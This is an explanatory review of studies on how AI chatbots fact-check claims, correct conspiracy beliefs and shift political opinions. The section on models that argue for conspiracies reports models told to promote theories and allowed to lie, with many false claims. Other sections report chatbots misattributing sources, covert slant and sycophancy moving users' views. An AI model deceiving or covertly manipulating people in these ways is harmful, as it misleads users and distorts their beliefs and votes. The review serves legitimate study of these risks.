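NPR compared the chatbots with four search engines, using two questions on each of 15 false claims. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the claim uncritically. Search pages failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), compared with 7% of the chatbots' answers. The standard was generous to search engines, because a page with nine false links and one accurate one would pass. But one of the four was Russia's Yandex, so the average may be unfair to Google.

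AI summaries at the top of search results failed to challenge the claims more often than the ordinary links below them did. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Bing's failed to challenge most of them. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers counted as failures still offered useful context and links.

A chatbot combines its sources into one answer, and its confident prose can make a weak source seem reliable. A list of links, by contrast, shows users that sources disagree. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, the chatbot attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published it, and the real source was a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

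A false answer in a private chat is normally visible only to the user and the company, so researchers have to guess what people ask and put the questions to the chatbot themselves. On social media, other people can see a false post and reply to it, report it or attach a note. These corrections can be flawed too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the Pravda network in Community Notes and in Wikipedia's sources, but because both are public, outsiders could search for the links and count them.

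One faulty model can also give the same false answer to everyone who asks, without anybody sharing it. Some chatbots answer more consistently than others. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, Gemini's verdict on a claim differed between repeated runs 17% of the time. If its false answers had occurred completely at random, the figure would have been about 23%, so many of them seem to have been due to chance. Caulfield's advice to have the chatbot look at the evidence again makes sense for such errors, but is less likely to help if every search returns the same unreliable page.

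The same centralisation makes errors easier to fix. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors by chatbots over five months and found that some answers had improved within days, with fact-checks among their sources. People who saw the earlier answers would have had to ask again to learn of the change.

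## How well chatbots correct false beliefs

A short conversation with a chatbot can weaken a false belief, mainly because the chatbot supplies specific facts. But a chatbot told to argue for a falsehood can be about as persuasive, and people trust a true headline less when a chatbot labels it false.

### Debunking conversations

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether a chatbot could correct false beliefs in 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50. The model was given the participant's reasons and told to argue against the theory. After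 three rounds of messages, the participant rated the sentence again. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. In the first experiment, 27% of the debunking group rated their theory below 50 after the debunking conversation, compared with 2% of the control group. The conversations also weakened belief in political theories, such as claims of fraud in the 2020 election (by 10.6 points). They had less effect on people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview (5.8 points).

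When the researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, average belief had hardly changed since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims, taken from example conversations about 11 kinds of theory, and found 127 true, one misleading and none politically biased. A sample this small could easily miss rarer errors. The task was also easier than most fact-checking, because the model's instructions already specified which side to argue and nearly all the theories were false.

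The drops amount to 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, while a meta-analysis of earlier attempts to counter conspiracy theories found an average of 0.16. This comparison exaggerates the chatbot's advantage. Everyone in the chatbot analysis started at 50 or above, so their first ratings were close together, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. In a group with twice that spread, a drop of 16.8 points would be less than 0.6 standard deviations. Many of the earlier studies also tested people who had not said they believed the theory, so there was less belief to reduce.

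### Facts, politeness or the machine

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why the conversations work by removing possible causes one at a time. They ran one experiment with GPT-4 and 1,290 participants, and another with GPT-5.2 and 903 participants.

| Model | Version of the conversation | Average drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Standard | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 | Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
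| GPT-4 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| GPT-4 | Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 | Participants warned that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Standard | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

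Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly weaker. In that version, the model used stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims and first responders. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

Politeness seems to matter much less. The model that was told only to inform made far less effort to build rapport and was just as effective. But the GPT-4 experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so politeness might still add a few points. The "no facts" instruction removed evidence, sources and logical argument together, so it is impossible to tell which matters most.

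The effect doesn't depend on people believing that a machine is more objective than a person. *Just the Facts* cites *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 955 people, in which belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Across three experiments, each extra point on a seven-point scale of trust in AI added about 2 points to the effect, but belief still fell by about 11 points among people with low trust.

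The back-and-forth isn't essential either, since a single tailored message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect. General information may work less well. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conspiracy beliefs fell more among people who had the conversations than among the controls, some of whom read a fact sheet instead. An earlier version of the paper reported an effect of 0.38 standard deviations after the Trump shooting. These results suggest that the model's main advantage is answering each person's own reasons, although the fact sheet may simply have contained less information.

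None of these experiments compared chatbots with a search engine or a well-prepared human debunker. Costello and colleagues suggest that a person with the same facts might do equally well. However, few people could have those facts ready for every theory a stranger might bring up.

### Fact-checks of headlines

Chatbots did much worse in an earlier test that required them to work out what was true. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some could choose whether to see them, some saw human fact-checks and some saw none.

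ChatGPT recognised 90% of the false headlines. But *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, reports that ChatGPT called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%. The human fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but ChatGPT's did not. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure.

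In two experiments with 705 Americans, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested GPT 5.1 with web search, a much newer model than ChatGPT 3.5. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale before and after asking a chatbot about each one. The table shows the average change in trust in the two experiments.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
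|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 and −1.02 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a correct one did good, so a chatbot would need to judge at least half of the true headlines correctly to do more good than harm. ChatGPT 3.5 judged only 15% of them correctly, which would explain much of its poor result in 2024. The chatbots in the newer experiments judged 80–91% of the headlines correctly.

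That accuracy may not carry over to everyday use. He and colleagues told their chatbots to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and took the false headlines from such sites, so the chatbots could often look up the answer. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues' *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2026) tested 15 newer models on more than 6,000 claims and found that reasoning and web search were not enough to make them reliable without a curated set of evidence.

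The debunking and headline results differ partly because the studies measured different things. In a debunking experiment, the researchers choose the conclusion and measure whether people give up a belief that is nearly always false. A model that cast doubt on everything could do well at this, but it would fail a headline test, which also measures whether people believe true headlines. The studies also covered different topics. A model's training data includes a great deal about the moon landing but may include nothing about last week's news.

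A tailored argument can also address a person's reasons for believing something, which a standard fact-check can't. But conversation doesn't protect people from a chatbot's mistakes. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could ask as many questions as they liked, and the wrong verdicts still changed their trust.

### Asking Grok and Perplexity on X

On X, users can tag Grok or Perplexity's bot under a post and ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million such requests in English between February and September 2025. When both bots checked the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other false, and the remaining disagreements were milder.

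Grok and Perplexity agree with professional fact-checkers somewhat less often than the fact-checkers agree with one another. On 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time. A later version of the study, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), used 188 posts and found 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the fact-checkers, which puts Grok close to human performance on this measure. But because the professionals disagree this often, their ratings are a poor guide to which of the bots' verdicts were wrong.

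Requests to Grok come disproportionately from Republicans, and requests to Perplexity from Democrats. Supporters of both parties questioned posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats, and both bots rated the Republicans' posts inaccurate more often.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

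Wack and Warren studied a sample of 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Confirming a true post is useful if the reader doubted it. Community Notes can't do this because X doesn't display notes that say a post is accurate. Professional fact-checkers seldom do it either; in a dataset covering 39 organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true".

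Grok also responds faster than Community Notes, and to far more posts. It typically replied within a minute. Only 3.3% of the posts users asked Grok about ever displayed a Community Note, and half of those notes appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. But Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30% of its answers. In another 60% it referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gives readers little to check.

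The 51.4% is based on Grok's own verdicts, so it doesn't show how many of the posts were true. As a partial check, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the posts. Where it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These figures are higher than the 52.6% in Renault and colleagues' study, probably because they leave out unclear cases. Neither study of requests on X recorded whether the people who asked changed their minds.

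### AI-written Community Notes

Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write Community Notes. Like human-written notes, these need approval from raters who usually disagree. R Street, a free-market think tank, found that AI systems wrote 7.4% of notes but 13.9% of those that X displayed, so an AI-written note was about twice as likely to appear as a human-written one. Each displayed AI note required 304 ratings, compared with 908 for a human one.

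*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field study on X, found that AI-written notes got more positive ratings than human-written ones across the political spectrum. Such ratings show that a note persuades people who usually disagree with each other, which is only indirect evidence that it is accurate. Raters most often complained that an AI note was unnecessary, which R Street attributes to systems trying to correct posts that make no factual claim.

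AI wrote about 11% of the Community Notes rated helpful on X in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Indicator also describes a study in which human contributors wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch on X than the earlier trend predicted. If people stop writing corrections because they can ask a chatbot, chatbots will have fewer human fact-checks to draw on.

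### Models that argue for conspiracies

If facts change people's minds, invented facts might too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model with secret instructions to argue for or against it. The instructions allowed the model to lie, except where the table notes otherwise.

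| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory (points) | Change when told to debunk it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

On average, GPT-4o promoted theories about as effectively as it debunked them, and its standard safeguards made no clear difference. Participants rated the promoting model as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. However, debunking produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of the promoting group.

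Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theory and left it about as effective at debunking it. This was partly because the model sometimes refused to promote the theory or argued against it. But it could still mislead people by selecting which true statements to present, and checking each sentence separately would miss that slant.

Unlike the other new models, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was told to promote in most conversations (62.5%), and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. A company can evidently build a capable model that mostly resists such instructions. These percentages come from models that had permission to lie, so they are weak evidence of how often a chatbot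 errs when nobody asks it to mislead.

Corrections can undo false beliefs that a chatbot has encouraged. One participant's belief that the government uses "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10 after a second conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this kind of correction left average belief about 6 points below its starting level. But participants received the correction straight after the deception, and they learned that the model had misled them. People deceived by a chatbot outside an experiment may never get a correction.

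People were more cautious about what they would say in public. The researchers had some participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After debunking, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by no more than 9 points for any model, and these increases could be due to chance. For ethical reasons, the posts were an exercise, so real sharing might differ.

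### When people think the model is biased

A chatbot's corrections are less persuasive if people believe that it favours the other party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Each discussed the question with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

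Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. After the conversation, agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who had seen this warning, compared with 1.20 points among those who had seen none. The warning reduced the conversation's effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16–40%). With the warning, 22% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 34% without it.

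People who had read the strongest warning stayed interested in the conversation, and they wrote more and argued more. The difference in the warning's effect between Democrats and Republicans was small enough to be due to chance.

He and colleagues found that political disagreement had a much weaker effect. They gave participants one chatbot that drew on left-leaning news outlets and another that drew on right-leaning ones. Both chatbots changed how much people trusted headlines, even people on the opposite political side. A chatbot's perceived politics mattered mainly when it confirmed a true headline that was far from the participant's own views, and only in the experiment that assigned people to both chatbots. When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

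The two studies' results may differ because He and colleagues only listed example outlets, while DiGiuseppe and Robison explicitly accused the chatbot of bias. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that a model would try to change their minds had no clear effect, so suspecting a model of partisanship may reduce its persuasiveness more than knowing it is meant to persuade. An accusation of bias can have this effect even if it is unfair. DiGiuseppe and Robison used the same model and instructions for everyone, but it was less persuasive to people who had read the accusation.

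## Whether slanted answers change political opinions

A conversation with a model can change someone's political opinions, especially if the model has instructions to persuade. A model that merely leans to one side can also change opinions, though usually by less. The experiments measured opinions and stated voting intentions, not actual votes.

### Models with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports by far the largest experiment, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

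The conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the model's position. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36–42% of the shift. The table shows how much more persuasive various changes made a model.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training for GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.5 |
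| Second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (Llama models) | +2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | +1.6 |
| Information about the user | +0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to personal data made models only slightly more persuasive here, although many people fear this kind of persuasion. Users may reveal most of the relevant information during the conversation anyway. Picking among draft replies made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group with a modest budget could also build a persuasive chatbot.

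The instruction to use facts worked better than all the others, including those to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims became less accurate as their number grew. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% were accurate without the instruction to use facts and 62% with it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

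The false claims seem to be a by-product of this method rather than the reason it works. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. That would also explain why GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when it could use only accurate arguments. Few true facts support conspiracy theories, while most ordinary policies have plenty of facts for and against them.

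Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Nature published the same month. The participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives the average shifts among people who opposed the model's candidate:

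| Election | Participants | Shift towards the model's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | more than 2,300 | 3.9 points for Kamala Harris, 1.5 for Donald Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 points |

Americans' opinions probably moved less because they had already heard so much about the candidates, especially Trump. In a related experiment on a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, opinions moved by 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect on support for candidates remained a month later.

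In all three countries, models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, even though all were told to stick to facts. A model checked the claims, so its own political lean could have affected the result. But professional fact-checkers had validated that model, and politically balanced groups of lay people confirmed the pattern. Gordon Pennycook, another senior researcher, compares the pattern with the finding that right-wing social media users share more inaccurate information. If models learned their arguments partly from such posts, they would repeat some of the errors.

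A point on these scales is not a percentage point of the vote, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. Lisa Argyle, a social scientist at Purdue University, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a conversation changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not their view of their own. But Rand said about one in 25 people in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported a different voting intention afterwards, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

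### Models that merely lean

Most users never encounter a model instructed to win them over to a candidate. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied the political lean that models already had. The researchers made 18 models choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times each, and 16 chose Biden every time. They then had 695 registered US voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. All three models favoured Biden in the conversations, although they had no instructions to persuade. Another 240 voters wrote down their own thoughts instead of talking to a model.

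Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4 after the conversations. Compared with the group that only wrote, the effect was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

Potter and colleagues also report a more dramatic figure, a rise in Biden's lead from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The figure counts anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote to his lead. About 24% of the undecided participants moved to Biden's side, some perhaps by so little that a single advert could have moved them back.

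How much of the shift came from the models' lean is also uncertain. Biden's supporters continued to give him an average of 93 points, while Trump's supporters raised him from 8.1 to 10.6. This suggests that the lean mattered, because Biden's supporters should have moved towards Trump if discussing policy simply made people less partisan. But Llama 3, which favoured Biden most strongly, had the least effect on Trump's supporters and the most on undecided voters. An obvious lean may sway people with no firm view and irritate those who disagree. Some Trump supporters complained about the models' left-wing stance and ended up supporting Trump more strongly.

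These three models are now obsolete, but other studies also find that a model's political lean can shift its users' opinions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 points towards that model's measured position. People who followed the news or were familiar with language models were no less affected.

A model's answer to a factual question can also influence people's opinions, even if its facts are accurate and nobody asked the model to persuade. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) found this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, which tested accounts of two 20th-century events, one of them the Seattle General Strike of 1919. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell calls the effects modest but thinks they could add up for people who often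 ask chatbots for facts.

To compare the effects of liberal and conservative bias, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo hidden instructions to answer as a liberal or a conservative, and left a third version neutral. In one task, 299 Democrats and Republicans played the mayor of a city and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant then discussed their budget with one of the three versions and could revise it.

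Democrats who had talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who had talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more. The versions used similar persuasion techniques but stressed different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a fairer society.

The size of these effects is a poor guide to the influence of ordinary chatbots, whose lean is usually weaker. The budget task also invited people to take advice, and 48% asked the model for its opinion. When the same participants asked about obscure political topics, only about 6% wanted the model's opinion, and most used it like a search engine. Biased versions still changed their views in several comparisons. On two topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral version moved both parties' supporters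 to the left, which left little room for the liberal version to move them further.

### Biased writing suggestions

A writing assistant can influence its user's opinions just by suggesting text. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text favoring one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a later survey. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

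Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in 2026 with 2,582 people. Science News's *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes among the issues. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, and most people were unaware of it. The suggestions had more effect than static text. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* reproduces the study's summary.

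*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, so they felt in control. But they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them, and they then reworked the ones they accepted using their own words and experiences. The study did not test whether this process causes the change in attitudes. It also used an assistant with strong opinions, so ordinary predictive text may have much less effect.

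The influence can also reach people who never use a chatbot. In Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues' *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI thought the writers who had used it sounded more opinionated. Texts that the AI distorted more were also more persuasive. Writers objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted versions, even after learning how the AI had distorted their writing.

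### Adverts, debaters and search engines

Persuasive chatbots have shifted opinions more than adverts in studies. The 3.9-point shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Professionally made video adverts about policy issues typically move opinions by about 4.5 points, half the average shift in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. But the conversations in that study lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than an advert, so adverts may persuade more people per minute of attention.

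Much of the effect doesn't require a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message written by the same model instead of talking with it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the message alone achieved about two-thirds of the effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. The two results may be compatible, since a study without a very large sample can easily miss an advantage of three or four points.

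Models have also been more persuasive than human experts in typed conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared them with ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The typed format probably helped the models, because they can produce a detailed reply in seconds. Debaters who are used to speaking to an audience might do better in person.

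Most people who use a chatbot for politics want information, so the most useful comparison is with web search. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They had 1,147 UK residents research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19) with either a search engine or one of three chatbots. Participants rated true and false statements about all four topics before and after doing the research.

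Research with either a chatbot or a search engine increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones. In the study's statistical model, research had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed this by only 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). The best estimate is therefore that the two work about equally well. But the interval extends well beyond ±0.05, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so the data can't exclude a modest advantage for either method. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users.

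Participants' political views became more progressive as they did their research, by almost the same amount whether they used chatbots or searched the web. The cause may be the information itself, or a left slant shared by the chatbots and the web pages people found. A study that tested only chatbots could easily have attributed the shift to the models' left lean. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Mistral model, so the comparison needs repeating with current models.

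In a separate test with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and neither instruction changed the results. This may not contradict the persuasion experiments, because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, and the main analysis compared belief in true and false statements without accounting for which side that was. Shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

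*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with a model, concludes that how much people learn depends more on their engagement and their sense of political competence than on the model's explanations. These experiments required participants to spend time on the subject, so someone who reads one answer and leaves may learn less than the participants did.

### Whether awareness protects people

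In a survey by Luettgau and colleagues just after the 2024 UK election, 62% of people who had used chatbots for political information considered them neutral. About half thought a chatbot had influenced their perspective, and 63% of those who reported an influence in a political direction said it was liberal. But people may not be good at judging what has influenced them.

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of those who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, and they were influenced about as much as those who didn't. Awareness might still offer some protection. The researchers asked about bias only after the conversation, and the people who noticed it may have received the most slanted answers. The sample was also too small to reveal a modest protective effect.

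Experiments that randomly assign warnings provide better evidence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation helped people resist a model that was trying to change their views. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a milder warning that the model was biased against the user's own party reduced persuasion by 23%, nearly as much as the strongest warning, which included a photo of Sam Altman. Both reduced persuasion significantly more than a message that mentioned bias but no political direction, so people seem to resist the other party's influence rather than imperfect technology.

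Warnings have a drawback when the model is correcting a misconception, as it was in that experiment. The strongest warning also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Constant accusations of bias could therefore lead people to resist accurate corrections as well as slanted answers.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people using the writing assistants beforehand and debriefed others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in attitudes. A suggested phrase becomes part of the user's own text, so people may not think of it as persuasion, whereas in a conversation they can see the model's argument and reply to it.

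### From an experiment to an electorate

The first obstacle to a large effect on society is getting people's attention. Researchers pay people to take part, while a campaign has to find voters who will talk to its chatbot voluntarily. Users of general chatbots mostly want practical help, and a request for help with a benefits form, for example, leaves little room for persuasion. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 89.5% of users' political messages were for seeking information, writing or processing documents, and many of those concerned matters such as public services.

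Repeated use could increase the effect. Suppose one conversation moves someone by 2 points and 38% of the shift remains after a month. With one such conversation a month, the shift would level off at 2 / (1 − 0.38), or about 3.2 points. With one a week and the same rate of fading, it would reach about 9 points. That is probably too high, because an argument should have less effect the tenth time someone hears it than the first. None of the experiments here followed people through months of ordinary use.

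The effect on an election also depends on how many voters are exposed. Imagine a two-party race with 10 million voters, 13% of whom consult a chatbot, as in Luettgau and colleagues' estimate for the UK. If slanted answers cause a net 1% of these people to switch from one party to the other, 13,000 votes change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 26,000 votes, or 0.26 percentage points. The general formula is:

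change in margin = 2 × share exposed × net share who switch × share of the effect that lasts until the vote

| Voters exposed | Net share who switch | Share of effect that lasts | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1% | all | 0.26 |
| 13% | 1% | one-third | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1% | one-third | 0.33 |
| 13% | 4% | all | 1.04 |

The 1% is invented, because nobody has a good estimate for ordinary use. The 4% matches the one in 25 Americans who reported a new voting intention after talking to a model instructed to persuade them, so it is probably much too high for a model that is slanted but not trying to persuade. Even the smallest result in the table could decide a very close race, but it would not change the outcome of most races.

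The calculation should also account for what people would have read otherwise. If a search engine would have moved their views just as far, switching to a chatbot makes no difference, however many people switch. Luettgau and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The effect would be larger if chatbots replaced a more balanced source, or if people who would otherwise have read nothing about politics started asking chatbots about it.

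If people chose chatbots that agreed with them, different users would get different slants. Liberals using a left-leaning chatbot and conservatives using a right-leaning one might move further apart without changing the election result. A single chatbot could have the same effect through sycophancy, by agreeing with each user. The effects of rival campaigns' chatbots would also partly cancel out, as those of their adverts do.

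Nothing similar offsets a lean that most of the popular models share. Each user's opinions may shift only slightly, but the shifts go in the same direction and don't depend on any campaign's budget. That direction could also change quickly, since a company can alter its chatbot's instructions for all users at once.
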